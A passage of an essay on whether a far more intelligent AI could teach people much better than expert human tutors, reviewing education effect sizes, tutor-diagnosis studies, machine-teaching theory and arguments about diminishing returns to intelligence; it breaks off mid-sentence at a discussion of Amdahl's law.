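# Can a vastly more intelligent agent do much better than human experts at explaining and teaching?

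## What the question asks and how learning from a teacher is measured

Teaching is everything that one agent does to produce lasting knowledge or skill in another, including explaining, choosing what the learner should practise, giving feedback and keeping up the learner's effort. Progress in artificial intelligence raises the question of what would change if the teacher were far more intelligent than any human, meaning much better at reasoning, prediction and planning in general, and its only aim were that the learner understand. The learner is an ordinary person with an unaltered brain. Would that person end up knowing much more than the best human teacher could have taught them, or only a little more?

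Some expect much more. They think teaching is mostly working out what a particular learner is thinking and what to say next, and that human teachers do this badly and a better mind would do it far better. Others think the learner sets the limit. People can attend to only so much, forget a good deal of it, and need long practice whatever the teacher does, so extra intelligence in the teacher soon stops helping. A third group thinks access to tutoring matters more than the tutor's intelligence. Most people never get enough hours with even a decent tutor, and in their view a cheap tutor of ordinary ability, available at any hour, would bring most of the possible gain. Someone can believe this about cost and still think that a far more intelligent teacher would add a great deal more, or nothing.

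This question is a narrower form of one Kaj Sotala (2016) asked in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which was how much more capable than humans a machine could become, and how easily. Drawing on the psychology of expertise, he argued that experts differ from novices in their mental representations, which people use to judge which cues matter, what to expect next and how to respond. He granted that prediction has real limits but saw no reason to think that humans are close to them. He expected sharply diminishing returns in the speed of learning at some point, but said we do not know whether that point is near the human level. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if it were, because the limits on the human brain are biological, such as the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the slowness of signals in neurons.

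Sotala's argument concerns a machine's own expertise. Teaching also depends on the learner, who is still limited by human biology. So even if the whole argument is correct, it doesn't establish how well the machine could teach.

*Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, a short undated note by Eric Chu, comes closer to the question. It lists four uses for explanations of what an AI model is doing: helping a person and a model work together, finding faults in the model, certifying its behaviour, and "AI pedagogy", in which the model tutors people on tasks where it outperforms them. Chu wrote that the difficulty was finding such tasks, and that chess was an obvious candidate. Chess is a good test because nobody disputes that the programs are stronger, and one can check whether their pupils play better afterwards. But a chess program has no general intelligence with which to work out why a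 pupil keeps blundering, so it can be far better than humans at chess without being far better at teaching it.

### What counts as a better teacher

Explaining is one part of teaching. It means giving an account that lets the listener grasp why something is so and use what they have grasped. Persuading only requires the listener to agree, even if they could not reconstruct the reasons or apply them to a new case. A very intelligent agent might be superb at persuasion, and might leave people with a strong feeling of having understood, without teaching them anything, so evidence that it persuades well is poor evidence that it teaches well.

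The effect of a teacher's intelligence also has to be separated from the other advantages of software. An AI tutor, meaning a language model set up to teach a student in conversation, is cheap, answers immediately at any hour, repeats explanations without irritation, and may draw on records of millions of earlier learners. If a school installs one and scores rise, we can't conclude that its intelligence was the cause, because a patient adult of average ability sitting beside every child for free might have done as well. We need to measure the return to intelligence, which is how much more a learner learns for each step up in the teacher's intelligence, with time, cost and learner held fixed.

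The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his 2014 book on superintelligence, which Sotala took up in a later version of his paper. Bostrom distinguished minds that are merely faster than ours, collectives of many smaller minds, and minds that are better in quality. Sotala placed his own notion of intelligence in the third category. He took intelligence to be skill at learning, from few observations, to predict which actions will best further one's goals. For a tutor, this is skill at predicting, from a few answers and a puzzled look, which remark or exercise will get this pupil to understand. The tutor's running estimate of what the pupil knows, misunderstands and will do next is called the learner model. Speed and quality are not fully separate, because a teacher that thinks a thousand times faster can try out fifty explanations in imagination before giving one, which looks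 to the pupil like better judgement.

"Much better" is ambiguous too, and the answer may change with its sense.

- *Faster or fuller learning.* The pupil covers the same material in less time, or retains more of it. A course in statistics takes six weeks and not twelve.
- *Wider reach.* People who would have given up on a hard subject now master it. Quantum mechanics becomes something that a large part of the population can follow.
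- *New knowledge.* The teacher passes on something that no human yet knows, such as why a strange-looking chess move is strong.

When the agent is teaching knowledge that is new to humanity, human experts have nothing to teach, so any success would beat them, but it is unclear whether success is possible. Bostrom's illustrations of quality in intelligence include animals that fail to reach human abilities even under intensive training by human instructors, which suggests that teaching may not close a large gap between teacher and pupil. When the aim is to help people learn existing knowledge faster, human experts are strong competitors, and it is unclear how much better an agent could do.

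How much better teaching could get depends partly on working memory, the few items a person can hold in mind and work on at once. Practice eases this limit by binding several pieces of information into a single item, called a chunk, as when a fluent reader takes in a whole word rather than its letters. Sotala cites a study of children learning musical instruments, in which those who had already played another instrument learned faster. The researchers suggested that reading notation had become automatic for these children, which left working memory free for the new instrument. A good teacher can free working memory in a similar way, for instance by having a piano pupil practise each hand alone before combining them. Much of the disagreement between the optimists and the pessimists is about whether a far more intelligent teacher could do this much better.

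### How to read an effect size

Most of the evidence comes as effect sizes. A researcher gives one group of students some form of teaching, leaves another group without it, tests both, and computes

effect size = (average score of the taught group − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

where the standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Say the comparison group averages 60 points on a test with an SD of 15. If the taught group averages 64.5, the effect is 4.5 ÷ 15 = 0.3 SD. If it averages 90, the effect is 2 SD.

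If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 62nd, and a gain of 2 SD moves a student from the 50th to about the 98th.

| Effect size | Where a median student ends up | Chance that a random taught student outscores a random untaught one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 52nd percentile | 51% |
| 0.1 SD | 54th percentile | 53% |
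| 0.3 SD | 62nd percentile | 58% |
| 1 SD | 84th percentile | 76% |
| 2 SD | 98th percentile | 92% |

Researchers long judged effect sizes by thresholds from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, points out that Cohen based them on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. Kraft collected 1,942 effect sizes from 747 randomised trials in schools and preschools that used standardised achievement tests. The median was 0.10 SD, and he proposes calling anything from 0.20 SD upwards large. He also notes that by the fifth grade (about age ten) students improve by about 0.40 SD or less in a whole school year, from all causes together. A true gain of 2 SD on such a test would therefore amount to at least five years' progress. Many interventions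 also fail. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of the effects in such trials are below 0.05 SD.

A modest average gain can still greatly widen the reach of teaching. Suppose that only people at least 2 SD above the average can pass some hard course, which is about 2.3% of them. If better teaching lifts everyone by 0.3 SD, about 4.5% can pass, nearly twice as many. For new knowledge, the gain cannot be calculated in SDs. Nobody in the comparison group knows any of the material, so they all score at the floor, the SD is zero, and the formula divides by zero. One has to test more directly whether the pupils can now do something that they could not do before.

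### Why published effects run large

A programme's measured effect depends partly on what the comparison group gets. Kraft gives the example of two preschool programmes in the United States, Perry Preschool and Head Start. In the Perry trial, nearly all the comparison children stayed at home with their guardians, while in the later Head Start study most of them attended some other centre. This is one reason why Perry looks better. An AI tutor may likewise be compared with no help, a textbook, an ordinary class or a skilled human tutor. Only the comparison with a skilled tutor helps show whether AI can surpass the best humans.

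The groups must also differ only in their teacher, but they often differ in other ways. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies behind two meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies) that credited ChatGPT with gains of 0.70 and 0.87 SD. In many of those studies, the ChatGPT group also had different teaching methods, different amounts of practice with the test or different amounts of time, and many reports gave too little detail to tell. The journal retracted the analysis with the higher figure in April 2026, citing discrepancies that undermined confidence in it. *ChatGPT in Education* (2025), a critique of the same literature, reaches a similar conclusion but notes that the pooled figures may understate the benefit as well as overstate it. Lawson and colleagues also point out that students who have the tool during the test will do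 better, much as they would in an open-book exam, and that this reveals little about what they learned. Learning should therefore be measured with an unaided post-test, which the learner takes after the teaching and without the tool.

The measured effect of teaching also depends on who writes the test. Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, compared 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes and found effects roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, analysed answers to individual test questions in 32 trials and put the gap at 0.14 SD, which is more than the median effect in Kraft's collection. An experimenter who writes both the lessons and the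 test can easily reuse the same wording or the same few key ideas. Gilbert and Soland cite an analysis of other trials in which removing a single question cut one programme's effect by 40%.

Independent tests can err the other way and miss learning that took place. A broad mathematics exam, for example, may contain hardly anything on the topic of a three-week course. The experimenter's own test may well be a fairer measure of whether somebody understood a particular explanation, provided that it includes some transfer problems, which are unlike those the learner practised. But if one teacher's effect on a narrow test is four times another's on a broad test, that does not show that the first teacher was four times as good.

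The measured effect also depends on when children are tested, because most gains shrink over time. Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, pooled 87 randomised trials that tested children again at least six months after the programme ended. The average effect was 0.30 SD at the end, 0.21 SD six to twelve months later and 0.07 SD after one to two years, though far fewer trials measured the longest interval. They suggest halving the initial effect to forecast the effect a year later. None of the types of programme they examined kept its full effect, and the programme's features did little to predict which gains would last. Another review, *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects*, concludes that the fading is not merely an artefact of measurement. But it need not mean that children forget what they learned, because an effect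 size is a difference between two groups and also falls when the children who weren't in the programme catch up.

Short trials with few students tend to report the largest effects. In Kraft's collection the median effect was 0.24 SD in studies of 100 students or fewer and 0.03 SD in those of more than 2,000. Part of that gap probably reflects journals' preference for striking results, but part may be genuine, since intensive programmes are expensive and researchers can afford to try them only on a few people. The best-known figure in the field, Benjamin Bloom's 2 SD for tutored students, came from small experiments that lasted three to four weeks and tested probability or cartography. Kraft notes that it is 8 to 20 times the effect on standardised mathematics tests in several recent studies of daily tutoring over a full school year. The length of Bloom's experiments may only partly explain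 this difference, because their tests were also much narrower. But the two are related, because after three weeks on a new topic, a test can consist entirely of what the tutor has just taught, and the untutored students have had no other chance to learn it. A general mathematics test covers what students have learned since they started school, so three weeks of tutoring would affect their scores less.

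## The view that a far more intelligent teacher would do much better

People who expect a large gain can accept that a pupil's memory and attention are limited, but they think human teachers waste much of both. For example, a pupil learns little from an hour's explanation that addresses a misunderstanding they don't have. These people think a far more intelligent teacher would know more accurately what the pupil thinks, could compare many explanations before giving one, and would choose and order examples better. It might also invent notations and concepts that make a hard subject easier.

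### Knowing what the pupil thinks

Human tutors often fail to notice what a pupil has misunderstood. In *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997), 11 biology and nursing undergraduates taught 22 eighth-graders, one at a time, about blood circulation. Twice per session, the pupil drew the path of blood through the body while the tutor drew what they thought the pupil believed. Equipment failures left 15 usable pairs, in which tutors recognised 63% of the gaps in pupils' knowledge but only 7% of pupils' false beliefs.

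The researchers also sorted the pupils' drawings into seven common pictures of the circulation. Tutors identified the pupil's picture 82% of the time if it was the most accurate of the seven and 15% of the time if it was any other. Even the 82% is weak evidence of insight, because the tutors mostly assumed that the pupil had got it right. Those who taught however they liked assumed it every time. In other sessions, tutors gave no information and only prompted the pupil to explain more, and they did somewhat better at spotting false beliefs (13% against none).

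These tutors were novices, but experience may not solve the problem. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) compared 21 biology teachers, who had taught for 13 years on average, with 25 biology students. Each tutored one pupil on the same topic. The researchers scored the pupils' pictures of the circulation from 0 to 11. By the end the pupils averaged 7.9, while the tutors' estimates averaged 10.1. The teachers overestimated by about as much as the students did, though they had a better sense of when their own judgement was unreliable. Herppich and colleagues cite a longer study by Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004), in which tutors also overestimated what pupils had right and underestimated what they had wrong. Both groups of researchers suspect that tutors start from their own understanding of the subject and don't adjust far enough towards the pupil's.

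Herppich and colleagues note that teachers do judge fairly accurately how a pupil ranks within a class. But a teacher can know that a girl is near the bottom of the class in biology without knowing that she thinks blood goes from the heart to the lungs and then straight to the feet.

Perhaps tutors stay poor at this because they seldom find out that they were wrong. Sotala reviews research on which professions produce real experts. Weather forecasters and chess masters improve with experience, while counsellors and personnel selectors mostly don't, and a main difference is that forecasters soon learn whether it rained. A tutor who explains something and gets a nod learns very little about whether the student understood. *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring*, an analysis of 44 sessions in which graduate students taught undergraduates research methods, found that students'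 replies to questions such as "Do you understand?" were very misleading. The most reliable sign of what they understood was the quality of their answers.

An AI tutor could predict each answer from every pupil it taught, compare the prediction with what the pupil wrote, and revise its learner model. Skill at prediction may also carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Sotala describes a forecasting contest in which the best amateurs, who had no special knowledge of most of the questions, predicted political events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. Predicting a pupil's next answer is about the most favourable case, because the prediction is short-range and the feedback is immediate. It would be much harder to predict which pupils will still care about chemistry in three years.

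In *How to Make Instructional Explanations in Human Tutoring More Effective*, Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl (2006) directly tested whether a better learner model produces more learning. Thirty advanced psychology students each taught a first-year student, by typed messages, how two theories account for depression and phobias. Half of the tutors could see on their screen whether the learner's knowledge was low, moderate or high, based on a short test. These ratings covered the field in general, the theory under discussion and two of its concepts. The other half did not see these ratings.

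| | Tutor saw the learner's knowledge | Tutor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of concepts (out of 10) | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Transfer to new clinical cases | 86% | 63% |
| False beliefs per learner | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Follow-up questions per learner | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The gap in transfer is about 1.1 SD, which is very large for so crude a hint. The experimenters measured it immediately, on their own test, with 15 learners in each group, so we should expect it to shrink in ordinary use. Still, the pattern makes sense, because any clear explanation will let a learner repeat a definition, but to use a theory on a new patient they need an explanation that connects with what they already think.

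This is the best evidence for the optimists' first claim, but it also gives a reason to doubt that a far more intelligent teacher would do much better. The tutors with the display were no more intelligent than the others. They had the results of a short test, which any teacher could set. If most of the benefit comes from knowing roughly what the pupil understands, a tutor of ordinary ability can get it with a good test. A far more intelligent tutor could then add only the benefit of knowing this in finer detail, and nobody knows how large that is.

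Michelene Chi, whose work did most to show that tutors misjudge their pupils, has a different doubt. In *Why students learn more from dialogue*, she and her co-authors suggest that tutoring may work mainly because pupils get so many chances to answer, ask and explain, not because tutors tailor what they say. Her findings make this plausible, since tutors who don't know what their pupils believe can hardly tailor much. But this is a claim about how existing tutoring works. If human tutors get good results while barely tailoring, a teacher that could tailor well might get better ones, and the experiment by Nückles and colleagues suggests that it would.

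The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a tutor who tailored her teaching well in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Karpathy worked on self-driving cars at Tesla and later founded an education company. He had studied Korean alone, then in a class of about ten, then with this private tutor. After a short conversation, she understood what he knew and what he didn't. She asked questions that revealed how he was thinking, and she always gave him material that was neither too hard nor too easy. He said that no language model at the time came close to this, and that the experience showed him how good the AI tutor he hoped to build would have to be.

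It is only one man's impression, and nobody measured how much Korean he learned. Optimists can say that it shows how much better tutoring gets when the tutor knows the pupil's mind, and that few people ever meet such a tutor. But Karpathy also said that with her he felt he was "the only constraint to learning", and that his own ability to memorise held him back. If that is right, an excellent human tutor had already removed every obstacle on the teaching side, and a far more intelligent one would have had little left to improve, at least for Korean vocabulary. He may have been wrong, though, because a pupil can't easily tell that a better explanation existed if he never heard it.

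### Comparing many explanations

A human tutor usually gives the first decent explanation that comes to mind. A faster and more capable mind could think of a hundred, estimate how the pupil would respond to each, and give the best one. We can partly calculate how much this would help.

Suppose the possible explanations differ in how much this pupil would learn from them, and that these amounts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let the correlation between the teacher's predictions and the true results be ρ, so that ρ = 1 means perfect foresight and ρ = 0 means guessing. If the teacher compares N explanations and gives the one with the highest prediction, the pupil gains on average

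gain over a typical explanation = ρ × σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the average height, in standard deviations, of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve. It is about 1.5 for ten draws and 2.5 for a hundred, and it grows ever more slowly.

| Explanations compared | Gain if ρ = 0.2 | Gain if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 σ | 1.2 σ |
| 100 | 0.5 σ | 2.0 σ |
| 1,000 | 0.6 σ | 2.6 σ |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 σ | 3.9 σ |

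A teacher that predicts its pupil well and compares ten explanations does better than one that predicts badly and compares a million. Speed therefore helps little without a good model of the learner, which is why optimists put so much weight on prediction.

Much of the disagreement with the pessimists is about how large σ is. If swapping one competent explanation for another typically changes a pupil's later test score by 0.05 SD, choosing the best of a thousand with ρ = 0.8 adds only 0.13 SD, but if the swap typically changes the score by 0.5 SD, the same search adds 1.3 SD. In the experiment on psychology students, better-informed explanations made no difference to recalling definitions but a great difference to using them, which suggests that σ is small for recall and much larger for use. A far more intelligent teacher might also think of explanations that no human would have come up with,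 which would raise the average quality of the explanations it chooses from.

### Choosing the examples

Computer scientists have worked out exactly how many fewer examples a learner needs when a teacher chooses them well, at least for simple kinds of learning. Suppose a trainee inspector has to learn how wide a crack in a bridge must be before it counts as dangerous. There are 1,023 photographs of cracks, sorted from narrowest to widest. The cut point between safe and dangerous cracks can lie in any of 1,024 places, including the two ends of the row, since the cracks may all be safe or all be dangerous. The trainee sees one photograph at a time, with the correct label. How many must he see to be certain where the cut point is?

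- *About 683 on average, if the photographs come in random order without repetition.* He can't be certain until he has seen both the widest safe crack and the narrowest dangerous one. In a random ordering of n items, the later of two particular items comes on average at position 2(n + 1)/3, which here is 2 × 1,024/3.
- *10, if he chooses the photographs himself.* He asks about the middle one, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Each answer halves the possibilities, and 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times.
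- *At most 2, if a teacher who knows the cut point chooses.* The teacher shows him the widest safe crack and the narrowest dangerous one. If all the cracks are dangerous, the narrowest alone is enough.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, made this idea general. A concept is a rule that labels every item positive or negative, and the learner starts with a class C of concepts that might be the right one. A teaching set for a concept c is a set of labelled examples that fits c and no other concept in C. The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever concept needs the most examples:

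TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over teaching sets T for c of |T|)

where |T| is the number of examples in T. For the cracks it is 2. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses the same kind of cut-point problem to argue that teaching needs a theory of its own. With random examples the learner's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and with well-chosen questions in proportion to 1/2ⁿ, while a teacher finishes the job with two examples.

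The contrast between 683 and 2 makes teaching look more powerful than it is, because the trainee rarely needs to be certain. If he guesses the middle of the remaining gap, he will misjudge an average of 1% of the cracks after about 50 random photographs or five good questions. Teaching with only two photographs also requires knowledge that the trainee lacks, but not great intelligence, because anyone who knows the cut point can pick the photographs on either side of it.

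For some classes of concepts, even a perfect teacher can do very little. Suppose that a machine has 1,023 components, and the trainee knows that either none of them is faulty or exactly one is. If one is faulty, the teacher only has to show him that one. If none is, each component he sees rules out only the possibility that that component is faulty, so the teacher, however intelligent, must show him all 1,023. Goldman and Kearns proved that no class with this many concepts can be harder to teach, and that any class this hard becomes easy once one particular concept is removed. In this example, if the trainee already knew that some component was faulty, one example would always be enough.

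A real teacher would just say that none of them is faulty. Goldman and Kearns count only labelled examples, and they exclude codes that a teacher and learner might agree on beforehand. That makes the theory most relevant to things that people can't easily put into words, such as how an infected wound looks or when a phrase sounds wrong in French. When a teacher can state the rule in a sentence, the hard part is usually getting the pupil to understand the sentence.

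### What pupils infer from the teacher's choices

A pupil can also learn from asking himself why the teacher chose these examples. In the faulty-machine case he might reason that a helpful teacher would have shown him the fault if there was one, so a sound component suggests that there is none. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a model with two linked equations:

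P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

h is the hypothesis the teacher wants to convey, d is the data shown, and P(h) is how likely the learner thought h was before seeing the data. The sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ the learner considers. In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the right hypothesis, and α sets how strongly. At α = 0 the teacher picks any true example at random, and at high α the teacher almost always picks the most helpful one. The second equation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, applied by a learner who knows the teacher chooses examples this way.

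In the faulty-machine case, the trainee at first thinks that the teacher picks components at random and that all 1,024 possibilities are equally likely. After he sees one sound component, his belief that none is faulty is about 0.1%. The teacher then chooses with this trainee in mind, the trainee allows for how the teacher chooses, the teacher allows for that, and so on. If α = 2, the trainee's belief after seeing the same single component rises with each round, from 0.1% to 50%, then 80%, 96% and 99.9%. By then, one example convinces him nearly as well as 1,023 would. If α = 1, the belief never gets above 0.2%, however many rounds they go through. The improvement depends on how sharply the trainee expects the teacher to choose, so a teacher can't achieve it through greater intelligence alone.

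*On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists some other measures of teaching that relax Goldman and Kearns's assumptions. One is recursive teaching, in which the learner may assume that the teacher would have used a short demonstration for any concept that has one. Recursive teaching also needs at most one example for the faulty machine.

Shafto and colleagues tested their model with games in which people first chose examples to teach a concept and then tried to infer a concept from someone else's examples. The concepts were simple rules, categories built around a typical member, and patterns of cause and effect. The model matched people's behaviour well in all three. This weakens the case for a much better teacher, since it suggests that untrained people already choose examples in roughly the right way. But the experimenters controlled what the learners knew beforehand,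 so the teachers hardly had to guess which hypotheses the learners were considering. Guessing this is much of the difficulty in a real lesson, and the studies of tutors show that people do it badly.

Some evidence suggests that people learn more when a computer chooses the examples. *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) used a program to work out the best training examples for people learning to sort simple items into two categories. People learned best when the program assumed a learner with limited memory, like a person, and less well when it assumed perfect memory. The best examples for people left out many borderline cases. So the two photographs that are ideal in theory, of neighbouring cracks on either side of the cut point, could be a poor choice for a real trainee, who might not be able to tell them apart.

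A computed timetable has helped in a real course too. In *Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review*, Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues (2014) randomly divided the material of a middle-school language course into three parts for each pupil. Pupils reviewed the first part only while it was current and the second on one spaced timetable for everyone. For the third, a program used a model of memory to select what each pupil should review and when. On an exam after the semester ended, pupils retained 16.5% more of the third part than of the first, and 10% more than of the second. The program had no general intelligence, but it kept track of what each pupil was likely to have forgotten, which a human teacher with thirty pupils can't do.

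### How hard it is to find the best examples

If good examples are hard to find, a more intelligent teacher might have a large advantage in finding them. Goldman and Kearns showed that the problem is hard in general. The teacher needs the smallest set of examples such that every wrong concept conflicts with at least one of them. This is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No known method always finds the smallest set in a practical amount of time on large cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

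A simple method gets reasonably close, however. At each step the teacher shows whichever example rules out the most remaining wrong concepts. The resulting list is longer than the shortest possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts. With 1,023 wrong concepts that factor is about 7.5, so a perfect teacher could at most cut the simple teacher's list to about an eighth. Often it couldn't cut it at all. The simple method already finds the ideal two photographs of cracks, and with the faultless machine both teachers need 1,023 components. A list seven times shorter would be an enormous gain in a classroom, but that is the most that greater intelligence could add in this respect, even where the simple method does worst.

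The simple method also needs a list of all the wrong concepts, and for realistic subjects nobody could write one down. Suppose a bird belongs to some species exactly when it has a red cap, a forked tail and a white belly, and that birds vary in 100 yes-or-no features. The pupil knows only that the rule requires certain features to be present or absent. There are 3¹⁰⁰ such rules, roughly a 5 followed by 47 zeros, and no computer could check them all. Yet the teacher needs only five examples, which are two birds of the species that differ in all 97 irrelevant features and three birds outside the species that each differ from the first in a different relevant feature. Goldman and Kearns proved that no shorter list works, and that a rule with r relevant features takes r + 2 examples, as long as at least one feature is irrelevant.

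This example supports the case for intelligence, because insight into the structure of the problem does what no amount of searching could. But two computer scientists only had to prove the result once, and now any teacher can use it by varying everything that doesn't matter and then changing the things that do, one at a time.

All these results also assume that the teacher knows which concepts the pupil is considering. If the pupil suspects that the species depends on the time of day of the sighting, the five examples may not rule this out, leaving him with a wrong idea that the teacher never thought of. So a far more intelligent teacher would probably gain more from guessing correctly what its pupils have in mind than from finding shorter lists of examples.

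### New notations and concepts

The optimists' boldest claim is that the right notation can make a hard task easy without changing anyone's brain. For example, to multiply 47 by 23 in our numerals, a child multiplies 47 by 3 to get 141 and by 20 to get 940, then adds the results to get 1,081. This takes four single-digit products and some carrying, and the child never has to keep more than a few small numbers in mind.

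In Roman numerals, 47 times 23 is XLVII times XXIII. You can work it out by writing XL as XXXX and multiplying every symbol in the first number by every symbol in the second, which makes 35 small products. Together they give eight Cs, two Ls, sixteen Xs, three Vs and six Is. Then five of the Is make a V, the four Vs make two Xs, fifteen of the eighteen Xs make three Ls, four of the five Ls make two Cs, and the ten Cs make an M. The answer is MLXXXI. None of this is deep, but it takes many more steps than in Arabic numerals, with many more places to go wrong, and the length of a Roman numeral is a poor guide to its size.

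The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of our numerals, because the Romans did serious arithmetic on counting boards, where a counter's position showed its value much as a digit's position does for us. Even so, it shows that people's limits depend partly on how they represent a problem. A notation can determine how much each item in working memory contains and how many items the pupil needs at once. If a far more intelligent agent could find something as good for quantum mechanics or statistics as positional numerals are for arithmetic, people who now give up on these subjects might be able to learn them.

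Some researchers think explanations could be much better than they are. In their 2017 essay "Research Debt", Chris Olah and Shan Carter argued that many fields are harder to enter than they need to be, because researchers leave ideas badly explained and half worked out, and get stuck with whatever notation came first. One example they gave is the convention that an object with extra electrons has a negative charge. But they blamed the problem largely on incentives, since researchers get little credit for making existing ideas clearer. To that extent, what is lacking is effort rather than intelligence, and able people could fix much of the problem if they were paid to do it.

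A common objection is that anyone can teach a good notation once somebody has found it. Positional numerals were a great invention, but ordinary primary-school teachers teach them every day. If a far more intelligent agent invented a better way to write quantum mechanics, it could publish a textbook, and within a few years human lecturers would be teaching from it. The agent would then have no advantage over them as a teacher.

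Pupils who learn from the new textbook are still better off because a more intelligent mind existed, though the objection is right about what happens afterwards. The speed at which such inventions come also matters. People in India used positional decimal numerals for centuries before they became common in Europe, and nobody knows how many equally useful ideas people have so far missed. In the same interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy described education as the technical work of building "ramps to knowledge", courses and simplified examples on which a learner never gets stuck. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that this would require finding someone like Karpathy in each field. Karpathy expected to hire human experts for the time being, though he thought AI might one day do most of the design better than he could.

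Whether a far more intelligent agent teaches much better depends on what one compares. If a human and an AI tutor both teach from a textbook that an AI wrote, a trial may find no difference between them, even if the textbook doubled what the pupils learned. Measuring that gain would require comparing the textbook with the best one that humans had written. A notation made to suit the way a single pupil already thinks would be harder for human teachers to adopt, because they would need to know her mind as well as the agent did. But she couldn't use it to read anyone else's books.

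Concepts may also be harder to pass on than notations. Researchers have tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas that they extracted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. The difficulty there is working out what the idea is, which someone has to do before anyone can explain it in a textbook. A teacher that understood both the idea and the pupil could work on that directly, and a book couldn't replace the teacher until the teacher had succeeded.

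## The view that the learner sets the limit

A teacher can't do a pupil's learning for her. The pupil has to pay attention, relate the new idea to what she already knows, try it out, correct her mistakes and practise until she can use it alone. People who expect little from a far more intelligent teacher can grant that it would explain things better than any human does, but they think the pupil would still have most of this work to do and would do it at about the same speed as before.

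This follows only if good human teachers have already removed most of the obstacles that teaching can remove. Otherwise pupils may still lose much of their time to poor explanations and badly chosen exercises. Karpathy's account of his Korean tutor is only weak evidence that the best teachers have removed those obstacles.

The AI researcher François Chollet has given a more general reason to expect diminishing returns. In posts quoted on the blog Noahpinion, he compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, since any improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly a sphere. He granted that clever humans had not quite reached that point. He also thought machines would have other advantages, mostly because they lack biological bottlenecks such as a small working memory. But a human pupil would still have those bottlenecks when taught by a machine.

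### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) about what AI could do for science, health and the economy. The essay lists five factors that limit what greater intelligence can achieve. Drawing on economics, he argues that extra intelligence adds little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He doesn't apply the list to teaching, but each factor has a counterpart there.

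The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, so a cleverer biologist still has to wait for them, and a tutor has to wait for the pupil. Suppose a tutor takes 10 seconds to think of a reply, and the pupil takes 50 seconds to read it and answer. A tutor that thinks a hundred times faster shortens the exchange from 60 seconds to 50.1. Amodei believes that many important discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so many AIs could pursue them at once despite such delays. But one pupil can't learn fractions and the algebra that builds on them at the same time, so adding tutors wouldn't speed up her learning in the same way.

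The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. A tutor's data are the pupil's answers. If a pupil has one of 30 equally likely misunderstandings, and each question shows only whether she gets it right, no tutor could be sure of finding the misunderstanding with fewer than five questions. Five questions take only a few minutes, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why the tutors whom Jeong and colleagues studied missed 93% of their pupils' false beliefs in whole sessions.

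The third is intrinsic complexity, which makes some things unpredictable for anyone. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that much human behaviour may be unpredictable in this way. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a forecaster who starts with an error a thousand times smaller can forecast only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Heninger and Johnson show that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this applies to the whole brain. Even if it does, a tutor mostly needs to predict the pupil's next few answers rather than her behaviour years ahead.

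Another factor is constraints from humans, such as laws, institutions and people's reluctance to change their habits. A teacher that cares about its pupil won't force her to study, and many students barely use the tutors they already have. The last factor, physical law, hardly matters here, because the biology of a pupil's brain limits her learning far more than the speed of light does.

Amodei finds the view that intelligence adds little as implausible as the view that superintelligence would transform the world in days, and he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in time. A commenter who replied to him on the forum LessWrong went further, and doubted that anyone could be confident there was no way to speed up or avoid most of them. Biologists might, for example, replace slow experiments on animals with faster ones on cells in a dish. A teacher can't replace the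 pupil with a faster one but can change what she has to do, so the disagreement is about how much of her work is unavoidable.

### If only the explanations improve

Suppose that a student needs 100 hours to learn a course, and spends 30 of them working to understand explanations and 70 practising. A perfect explanation, which she grasps at once, saves her 30 hours. She finishes in 70 hours, so she learns 100 ÷ 70 = 1.43 times as fast, and no further improvement in the explanations can help her. Computer scientists use the same sum, which they call Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when they speed up one part of it. In general,

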